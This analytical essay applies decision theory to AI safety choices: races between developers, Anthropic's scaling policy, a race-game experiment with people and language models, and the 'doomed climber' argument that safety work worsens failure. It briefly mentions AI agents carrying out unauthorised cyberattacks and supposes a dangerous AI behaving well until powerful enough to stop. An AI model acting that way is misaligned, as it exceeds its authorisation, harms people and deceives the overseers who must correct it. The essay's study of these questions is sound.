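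A dominance argument for dropping safeguards also has to show that a company should drop them if its rivals keep theirs. But Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' risk reduction, and to delay development until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. So Anthropic thinks the best choice depends on what its rivals do, and neither dropping safeguards nor keeping them dominates.

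### How the rival responds

The developers' table has the same fault as the argument for disarmament if the company's choice affects the rival's. In the formula d − Δg, the advantage d is 10 and the gap g is 60. Keeping the safeguards is therefore better if dropping them raises the probability that the rival drops its own by more than one sixth, or about 17 percentage points. For example, if the rival drops its safeguards with probability 0.3 when the company keeps its own and 0.6 when it doesn't, then

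V(keep) = 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62

V(drop) = 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 30 = 54.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons to expect such a response between countries. If one country races, its opponent may become convinced that it must race too or be dominated. A country that holds back can use deterrence or offers of cooperation to discourage its opponent from racing. They don't say what a country should do if it is certain its opponent will race regardless, because they think no country is in that position.

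Their argument depends on this response more than their tables suggest. They lower the value of a race between both countries from 2 to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive military advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, but it is still weakly dominant. If its opponent holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races. If its opponent races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So a country should still race if it thinks its opponent has even a small chance of racing and its own choice won't affect that chance.

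The opponent's response can reverse that conclusion. If the opponent races with probability 0.6 when the country races, racing is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. Holding back is worth more if it lowers the opponent's probability of racing below 0.4. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so this threshold is just an illustration.

### The company's own accidents

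The values in the table's cells may also be wrong. Dropping safeguards makes an accident with the company's own AI more likely whatever the rival does, but someone filling in the table may think only about the lead the company would gain.

Suppose that the values above leave out such accidents, that the safeguards would prevent them, and that an accident would leave the company with 0. Let a be the probability of an accident without the safeguards. Dropping the safeguards is worth 90 × (1 − a) if the rival keeps its own and 30 × (1 − a) if it doesn't. The better choice in each column depends on a.

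| Probability of an accident | If the rival keeps safeguards | If the rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/9 | Drop | Drop |
| Between 1/9 and 1/3 | Keep | Drop |
| Above 1/3 | Keep | Keep |

Neither act dominates in the middle row, which is how Anthropic describes its own situation. Keeping the safeguards dominates in the last row. If an accident were a catastrophe worth −100 to the company, the thresholds would fall from 1/9 and 1/3 to about 5 and 8 percent.

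The company needs to know about its own models to estimate the risk of an accident, and about its rival to predict the rival's response. The two effects can also combine. Suppose an accident is worth 0 and dropping safeguards carries a 5 percent risk of one. That risk alone is too small to make keeping them the better choice, whatever the rival does. But if the rival would drop its safeguards with probability 0.3 when the company keeps its own, the risk reduces how much dropping them must raise that probability for keeping them to be better, from 17 percentage points to about 11.

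### When the argument is sound

The argument works if the companies choose in secret, at the same time and only once, and if the values in the table are right. Neither company can then react to the other's choice, so dropping the safeguards has the higher causal expected utility. Keeping them could still have the higher expected utility by Jeffrey's formula if the companies think so much alike that each one's choice is evidence about the other's, as with the twins.

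The dominance argument requires that a company's choice not affect what its rivals are likely to do, and few decisions about safeguards meet that condition. Companies publish safety policies, hire each other's staff and have to make similar decisions about the next model, so rivals can often find out about a choice and respond to it. A company comes closest to meeting the condition when it quietly reduces its testing of a model that only its own employees use. Even then, it has to consider what its rivals will do if they find out.

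### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early mathematical treatment of this problem, already included the risk of a team's own accidents. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

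Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, the other teams get 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

In this model, complete safety weakly dominates taking no precautions, because a team that wins without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and no outcome is worse than that. But a team may still be tempted to take slightly fewer precautions than the others. Armstrong and colleagues therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

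The calculation is short if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when

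s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the safety level is 1/2, so the probability of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it rises to 80 percent. If there are two teams and their enmity is only 0.5, they choose complete safety and there is no risk of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. In the example with two teams and e = 1, the probability of disaster rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if each team learns its own capability, and also if every team's capability is public. When capabilities are public, the leading team can take only the precautions its lead allows, so two closely matched teams take hardly any. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more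 than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut their precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The teams in this model choose once, so none can respond to another's choice. But Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting safety a little because the others have. In that case, one team's cuts lead its rivals to make more cuts, so a team that foresees this has a reason not to start.

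### Races in which developers can react

Fudenberg and Koh model such reactions. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and each can see the other's progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed rate slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above this threshold, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk can grow as the firm gets further above it. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

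If the risk is low, racing at full speed is an equilibrium and lasting restraint by both firms isn't. If the risk is high, the reverse is true. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, so with the same payoffs, the firms may race or hold back depending on what each expects the other to do. Predicting that rivals will race regardless can therefore help cause them to race.

The firms in this model care only about profits, but they can still hold back. When they are equally advanced and not too far above the safety threshold, both wait for safety research to catch up. If one gets ahead, the other races until it catches up, so the first firm gains only a temporary lead and increases the risk they share. Faster safety research and more patient firms make restraint easier to sustain, but even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race.

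Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide new capabilities for a while. This makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The result is compatible with the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, because the two models are about different kinds of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how capable their rivals are before making a single choice, whereas firms in the newer model see what their rivals have just done and can respond. The newer result is more relevant to a company deciding whether to secretly drop a safeguard.

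Other recent models include less of this choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that both players learn about safety at the same fixed rate, so neither can gain an advantage by spending less on safety research. It suggests, as an extension, letting each player choose its spending. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, the risk that a developer imposes on others, and the contest itself. This distinction helps in judging a company's explanation for dropping its safeguards. If the company would have dropped them out of impatience anyway, its rivals' behaviour isn't the real reason.

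### A race game with people and language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race game in which they repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with language models. In each round, Unsafe yields 2.4 if the other player chooses Safe and 2.0 if the other player chooses Unsafe, while Safe yields 1.0 and 0.6 in the same two cases. Unsafe also moves a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1. Unsafe therefore strictly dominates Safe within a round, as Pham and colleagues point out.

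The race lasts nine rounds on average, and neither player knows when it will end. Whoever has gone furthest wins a prize of 100, or half of it in a tie. But a winner may lose everything, and the risk is proportional to how often that player chose Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the risk is 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. In the 90 percent version, the expected payoffs for a player who always makes the same choice are as follows.

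| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 12.2 | 6.8 |

Always choosing Unsafe is now slightly better against an unsafe rival and much worse against a safe one. So an act can dominate in every round without dominating over the whole race. If the maximum risk is only 10 percent, the bottom row becomes 109.4 and 61.2, and always choosing Unsafe dominates always choosing Safe.

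Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. In the baseline case of one statistical model, an opponent's Unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that raises the probability to about 65 percent.

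That figure happens to be close to the one sixth that would reverse the developers' argument, but it can't be used as an estimate for AI companies. It comes from an exploratory analysis of a game between strangers, and the threshold depends on invented values. The analysis does suggest that people respond to a rival's recklessness even when nobody has told them to.

The language models' choices are poorer evidence because they may not reflect any understanding of the game. Pham and colleagues found that the seven models they tested responded to opponents in different ways. Models that could recall the rules sometimes lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated expected payoffs.

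### How AI companies respond to one another

Anthropic's policy of February 2026 is unusually direct evidence because it states how the company intends to respond to its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But this commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The company also promises to match its competitors' safety measures, but only if all the relevant competitors have strong ones.

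A rival could therefore weaken Anthropic's commitments by dropping its own safeguards. If doing so let the rival catch up, Anthropic's promise to delay would no longer apply. A single competitor without strong safety measures also releases Anthropic from its promise to match the others. The probabilities of the columns in the developers' table therefore depend on whether the rival drops its safeguards.

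The policy also limits this effect. Anthropic says it will maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. In an April update, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. The July 2026 version still included the appendix on competitors.

These conditions have a precedent in the earlier policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that it committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, but a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its standards if competitors didn't meet similar ones. Anthropic used to start from strict requirements that it could relax, whereas it now starts from weaker requirements and adds to them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone at Anthropic who had pushed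 for the change accepts that the old policy easily gave the impression of a binding promise to pause.

Companies can also copy each other's precautions. According to Williams and Freund, eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first version of its policy in 2023, and many modeled theirs on it. Williams and Freund worry that some will now use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If so, the harm from dropping the promise to pause would extend well beyond Anthropic's models.

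In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and that Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. His proposal has three steps, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. First, Anthropic would give independent evaluators the same access to its systems as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek wider agreements, including with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own.

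Embedded evaluators would make it harder for a company to drop safeguards in secret, and so remove one of the conditions the dominance argument needs. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied that his company would admit them too, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he did not endorse the whole plan.

Altman's pledge looks like a response to Anthropic, but we can't tell how large Δ is without knowing how likely OpenAI would have been to admit evaluators if Anthropic had not done so first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. Both companies also knew about a recent incident in which AI agents from OpenAI had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. That incident might have led both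 to accept evaluators even if each had ignored the other, much as a gene might lead people both to smoke and to get cancer.

A company gives up much less by pledging to admit evaluators than by pausing development, so a rival that copies the pledge may be unwilling to copy a pause. The way rivals respond to a new safeguard also doesn't show how they would respond if a company dropped an old one. They might match improvements slowly and cuts immediately, or the reverse.

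Amodei offered further evidence in a follow-up essay later in 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this. If he is right, a company that drops a safeguard could lose staff as well as affect its rivals, which would lower d and raise Δ. But this is Amodei's own claim, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates mention a practice because they think it will help them get the job.

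Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence while it tries to set an example, and that other companies copy both. A company that keeps its safeguards but continues to race may therefore encourage its rivals both to be more careful and to go faster. The developers' table can't represent this because it includes only the choice of whether to keep the safeguards, not how fast to go.

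## Claims that AI safety work is futile or makes failure worse

A company that drops its safeguards because of its rivals may still believe they work. Other arguments against safety work apply even to a company with no rivals. One is that the work is pointless, because AI will turn out either safe or catastrophic. Another is that the work is harmful, because it delays failure until AI is powerful enough to do more damage.

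### Unnecessary or useless

The claim that safety work is pointless has the same form as Dummett's argument against taking precautions in an air raid. Reconstructed, the argument is that if AI turns out safe, the work was unnecessary, and if AI turns out catastrophic, the work was useless. In both cases the work used resources and achieved nothing, so nobody should do it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the work costs 1 and a catastrophe costs 100.

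| | AI turns out safe | AI turns out catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Skip safety work | 0 | −100 |
| Do safety work | −1 | −101 |

Skipping the work is better by 1 in each column, but the columns are outcomes, and safety work is meant to change which one occurs. If the probability of a catastrophe is 0.7 without the work and 0.5 with it, skipping is worth −70 and doing the work is worth −51, so the work is better by 19. It would be worth doing if it lowered that probability by more than 1 percentage point.

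Someone who still thinks the work is futile could redefine the states, as in the smoking case, to describe how hard it is to make AI safe. Suppose the three states have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and that the work succeeds half the time in the middle state.

| | Safe by default (0.3) | Solvable with effort (0.4) | Unsolvable (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip safety work | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Do safety work | −1 | −51 | −101 |

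Safety work doesn't change how hard the problem was to begin with, so an act that was better in all three columns would be the better choice. Skipping the work is better by 1 in the two outer columns but worse by 49 in the middle one, so it doesn't dominate. The expected utilities are again −70 for skipping the work and −51 for doing it.

The argument therefore fails on either reading of "safe" and "catastrophic". If they are outcomes, both comparisons are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. If they mean "safe with or without the work" and "catastrophic with or without the work", the conclusion would follow if these were the only possibilities, but they leave out the case in which the work makes the difference. The argument is persuasive because it is easy to accept the comparisons in one sense and draw the conclusion in the other.

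Someone defending the argument would have to show that the middle state is very improbable. With these numbers, the work is worth doing if that state has a probability above 2 percent. If the work had only a 5 percent chance of success in that state, the threshold would be 20 percent. A person could reasonably believe that the state's probability is below the threshold, but would need evidence about AI to support this.

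The comparison in the "unsolvable" column is also doubtful. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive. AI might never become extremely powerful, either because the science is too hard or because people ban the research. If it does, it might have no goal that leads it to destroy us, or we might be able to detect and disable any system that has one. They add in a footnote that if all four fail, we should still try to delay the end. Safety work that delays the end can then be worth doing even if the problem is unsolvable.

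Each route to survival also calls for different work. If we survive because the science is too hard, nobody needs to prevent extinction by AI, though researchers could still work on lesser harms such as misinformation. If survival depends on a ban, research on giving AI better goals may achieve little while campaigning for the ban achieves a lot. So a good argument that one kind of safety work is futile wouldn't show that the others are.

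### The doomed climber

The argument that safety work does harm comes from Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), "AI safety: A Climb to Armageddon?", which they posted online in May 2024 and published in *Philosophical Studies* in July 2025. They present the argument as a philosophical puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is hard to believe.

Cappelen and colleagues imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to help her climb. The chalk is a safety device, but it won't prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be wrong, because it would only let her get higher first, so that she might die instead of breaking a few bones.

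The argument about AI has four premises:

1. Certain failure: an AI safety failure will happen.
2. Getting worse: the greater AI's expected power at its first failure, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Comparison: safety measures raise AI's expected power at its first failure.
4. Common decency: we shouldn't do something if we expect things to go worse than they would if we didn't do it.

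It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The preprint defines a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to sterilising surgical instruments or using checklists for aircraft maintenance, because these precautions don't obviously make the instruments or the aircraft more dangerous over time.

Many people who want more safety work would accept the second premise. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, finds in the reasoning of three pessimistic speakers both the idea that damage grows with capability and the complaint that safety research is underfunded. These views are consistent if safety research can prevent the failure, a possibility the first premise rules out.

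### Why Jeffrey's objection doesn't apply

Cappelen and colleagues compare expected outcomes rather than arguing from dominance, and they let the choice affect how powerful AI is when it first fails. Jeffrey objected to the argument for disarmament because it ignored this kind of effect, so his objection doesn't apply here.

It does apply to a simple argument for safety measures. Suppose they reduce the damage from a failure by 5, however powerful the AI is.

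| | First failure while AI is weak | First failure while AI is powerful |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | −10 | −100 |
| Safety measures | −5 | −95 |

Safety measures dominate. But suppose the first failure has a 0.1 probability of coming while AI is powerful if there are no safety measures, and a 0.8 probability if there are. Then

V(no safety measures) = 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−100) = −19

V(safety measures) = 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × (−95) = −77.

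The formula d − Δg gives 5 − 0.7 × 90 = −58. With these utilities, safety measures are better only if they raise the probability of a powerful failure by less than about 6 percentage points. Someone who defends them only by pointing out that they limit the damage from any failure repeats the disarmament advocate's mistake. Causal decision theory gives the same result, because the measures are supposed to cause the delay.

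The four premises support the conclusion, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Cappelen and colleagues discuss three kinds of reply, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism.

### Optimism

Optimists deny that failure is certain. According to Cappelen and colleagues, they have to claim that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Claiming only that safety measures will make disasters rarer isn't enough, because the next disaster would then probably come later, when AI can do more harm.

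Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. The first, which they call bottlenecking, is that every safety mechanism depends on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or a switch that cuts the power, and there is a realistic limit to how reliable these can be.

The perfection barrier is the problem that safety requires precision, whereas a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and each further improvement may be harder still.

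The third reason, equilibrium fluctuation, is that even if the power to protect and the power to harm grow at the same rate, one will sometimes get ahead of the other. A brief period when the power to harm is ahead could be enough for a disaster, and the later it comes, the worse the disaster will be. This is a reply to the hope that more powerful AI will also be better at making AI safe.

### Mitigation

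Mitigators accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation faces the same bottlenecks as prevention and a higher perfection barrier. They argue that anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing a rock, but cancelling the ripple takes very precise intervention, and deaths can't be reversed at all.

They also warn that mitigation may spread out the times at which AI could fail. Suppose damage equals the square of the number of years until failure. A failure in year 5 then causes damage of 25. If failure is equally likely in year 1 and year 9, the average time to failure is still five years, but the average damage is 41.

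This is a good point, but it can also count in favour of safety measures. Suppose that without them AI would fail in year 1 or year 9, with equal probability, and that with them it would certainly fail in year 6. Suppose also that the harm equals the square of the year in which AI fails. The measures then raise the average time to failure from 5 years to 6 but lower the average harm from 41 to 36. If AI's power grows steadily with time, the comparison premise is true here and the getting-worse premise is false.

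Cappelen and colleagues also concede that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea. Handles make the climb easier, but the climber can also grab them to slow her fall, so she may get higher and still be less badly hurt. Finding out how many actual safety measures are like handles and how many are like chalk would take a detailed study.

### Holism

Holists accept that safety measures will make the first failure worse, but think we should consider everything that happens, not just the first failure. The preprint treats this as a challenge to the comparison premise. It seems closer to a challenge to the getting-worse premise, because holists agree that AI will be more powerful when it first fails but deny that the world will be worse overall.

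One of the preprint's examples shows why the first failure can be a poor guide. A terrorist is going to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first successful attack would then kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, because 2,000 fewer people would die in total.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI is different because nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen anyway. A superintelligent AI might ignore us. An early disaster might also lead people to prevent a later one. And if AI seems safe, it may attract more funding, which would bring the final disaster sooner. They concede that this kind of case is complicated.

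Other holists hope to learn from a serious first failure, or expect the benefits of AI to outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues answer that learning faces the same bottlenecks, and that if withholding chalk is right for one climb, it is right for every climb. They consider the bet on benefits speculative because an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

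The answer about repeated climbs is the weakest of these. Just as a climber who breaks a few bones can try again, developers can repair a system and build a more powerful one. If each failure without safety measures does 10 units of harm, ten of them do as much harm as one failure that does 100. Withholding safety measures helps only if the early failures slow AI development or change how people do it.

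### How reliable safety work would have to be

The argument doesn't require failure to be certain. Suppose failure is certain without safety work and causes a loss of 10, while failure with safety work causes a loss of 100. If p is the probability of failure with the work, the expected loss is 100p with the work and 10 without it. The work therefore reduces the expected loss only if p is below 0.1. If doing the work adds a loss of 1, the threshold is 0.09.

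The threshold depends on the ratio of the two harms, and a much larger ratio would help Cappelen and colleagues' argument. Suppose a failure without safety work would kill 10,000 people and a failure with it would kill all eight billion. If only deaths count, safety work is worthwhile only if p is below about 1 in 800,000. It is hard to imagine fallible people achieving that. But this calculation assumes that without safety work there would be one small failure and no large one afterwards.

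The chance of failure also depends on the length of time considered. *AI Survival Stories*, which also discusses bottlenecking and the perfection barrier, considers a few thousand years, over which small risks add up. A constant risk of 0.1 percent a year gives about a 10 percent chance of failure over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. So if human fallibility puts a fixed lower limit on the yearly risk, failure is almost certain eventually.

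Fallibility alone doesn't make failure certain. If the risk is 5 percent in the first year and halves every year after that, the total risk never exceeds 10 percent. Optimism depends on the risk continuing to fall in roughly this way. Equilibrium fluctuation is a reason to expect setbacks, but it doesn't prove that they will be large enough to make failure certain.

Developers can also use several safeguards at once. If three safeguards each fail 30 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all three will fail together only 2.7 percent of the time, well below 0.1. If they always fail together, they will do so 30 percent of the time. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines conditions that could defeat many safety techniques at once, and warns that such shared weaknesses make joint failure more likely. Adding safeguards is therefore much less useful if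 they share a weakness.

Cappelen and Hawthorne, who worked on both papers, don't treat the worst failures as certain in *AI Survival Stories*. *AI Survival Stories* estimates the probability that AI destroys humanity by multiplying the probabilities that each of four routes to survival fails. If each route has a 10 percent chance of success, given that the earlier ones have failed, the result is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. The result falls to 6.25 percent if each chance is 50 percent, and to 0.01 percent if each is 90 percent.

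These figures don't contradict the certain-failure premise, because an AI could kill 10,000 people without destroying humanity. But an argument shouldn't combine near-certainty about a failure of that size with the harm of extinction. It should average the harm of failure with safety work over all the failures that might come first, many of which would be far less severe than extinction.

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) objects that *AI Survival Stories* doesn't establish that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they meant only to give reasons for thinking alignment less likely to succeed, not to prove that it will fail. This is sensible, but such reasons don't establish that failure is certain, which the argument about the climber assumes.

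### Accidents as warnings

*AI Survival Stories* also describes how an early failure could prevent a worse one. In its example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody stops AI from becoming more powerful, and in 2040 a system that can get around the technology destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned AI research in time.

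Suppose the accident would do 10 units of harm and the later catastrophe 100, and that only a ban could prevent the catastrophe. Preventing the accident then results in 100 units of harm. Letting it happen results in an expected 10 + (1 − b) × 100 units, where b is the probability that the accident leads to an effective ban. So preventing the accident is worse if b is above 0.1. If the catastrophe were less than certain without a ban, b would have to be higher.

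We can't learn much about b from history. *AI Survival Stories* notes that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships and that the accident at Three Mile Island had a lasting effect on nuclear power in the United States. But cars kill over a million people a year and nobody has banned them. The paper accepts that safety work has this hidden drawback, but it doesn't conclude that people should let any particular accident happen. It recommends "accident leveraging", which means using accidents to win support for a ban.

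Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, agree that preventing accidents could backfire but doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of an uncertain ban. They also point out that the warning may never come, because a dangerous AI might behave well until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to. In that case, withholding safety measures wouldn't produce the small early failure that the climber argument relies on.

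Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they support responding to accidents, not causing them. Sterri and Skjelbred think it would be hard to use an accident to argue credibly for safety after doing nothing to prevent it, which suggests that responding to accidents may even require safety work.

### Safety work that helps the wrong people

Safety work could also increase the danger by making AI easier to misuse. The philosopher Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that if it becomes easy to give AI systems human goals, criminals and hostile governments will find it easier to give them harmful ones. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini doubts that progress on alignment is harmful overall. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) also describes a trade-off between the risk from AI with the wrong goals and the risk that people will misuse AI that does what they want.

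Such a trade-off doesn't show that the work is harmful, because the two effects may differ in size. If alignment work lowered the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by 10 percentage points and raised the probability of an equally bad catastrophe from misuse by 3 points, it would still be worth doing if it didn't cost too much.

### Chalk, or a reason to stop climbing?

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper on the doomed climber, one commenter asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion. That is too harsh, since someone could accept that AI will fail without noticing that this might count against safety work. Another commenter thought the argument was excellent and applied to their own alignment proposals.

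A third objected that the argument overlooks a pause in AI development, the main measure that many safety advocates want. This is a good objection to treating all safety work like chalk. A pause would stop the climber from going higher, so while it lasted it wouldn't raise AI's power at its first failure, and the comparison premise would be false of it.

The premise is more plausible for measures that make AI more useful. Sterri and Skjelbred give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. It began as a way to align AI with what people want, and it has arguably been crucial to making AI systems reliable enough to sell. A developer who uses it may therefore earn more to spend on building more powerful systems.

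However, developers are more reluctant to adopt measures that hold AI back. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* uses the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up by using a safety measure, and notes that a higher tax gives developers a stronger incentive to proceed unsafely. Developers could avoid a catastrophe by building only AI as weak as the systems of 2010, but many would refuse because more capable systems are so valuable.

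Cappelen and colleagues write that, depending on how seriously people take the argument, it could support a ban on some AI research, restrictions on hardware, or moving resources away from certain kinds of safety work. They don't conclude that developers should carry on without precautions.
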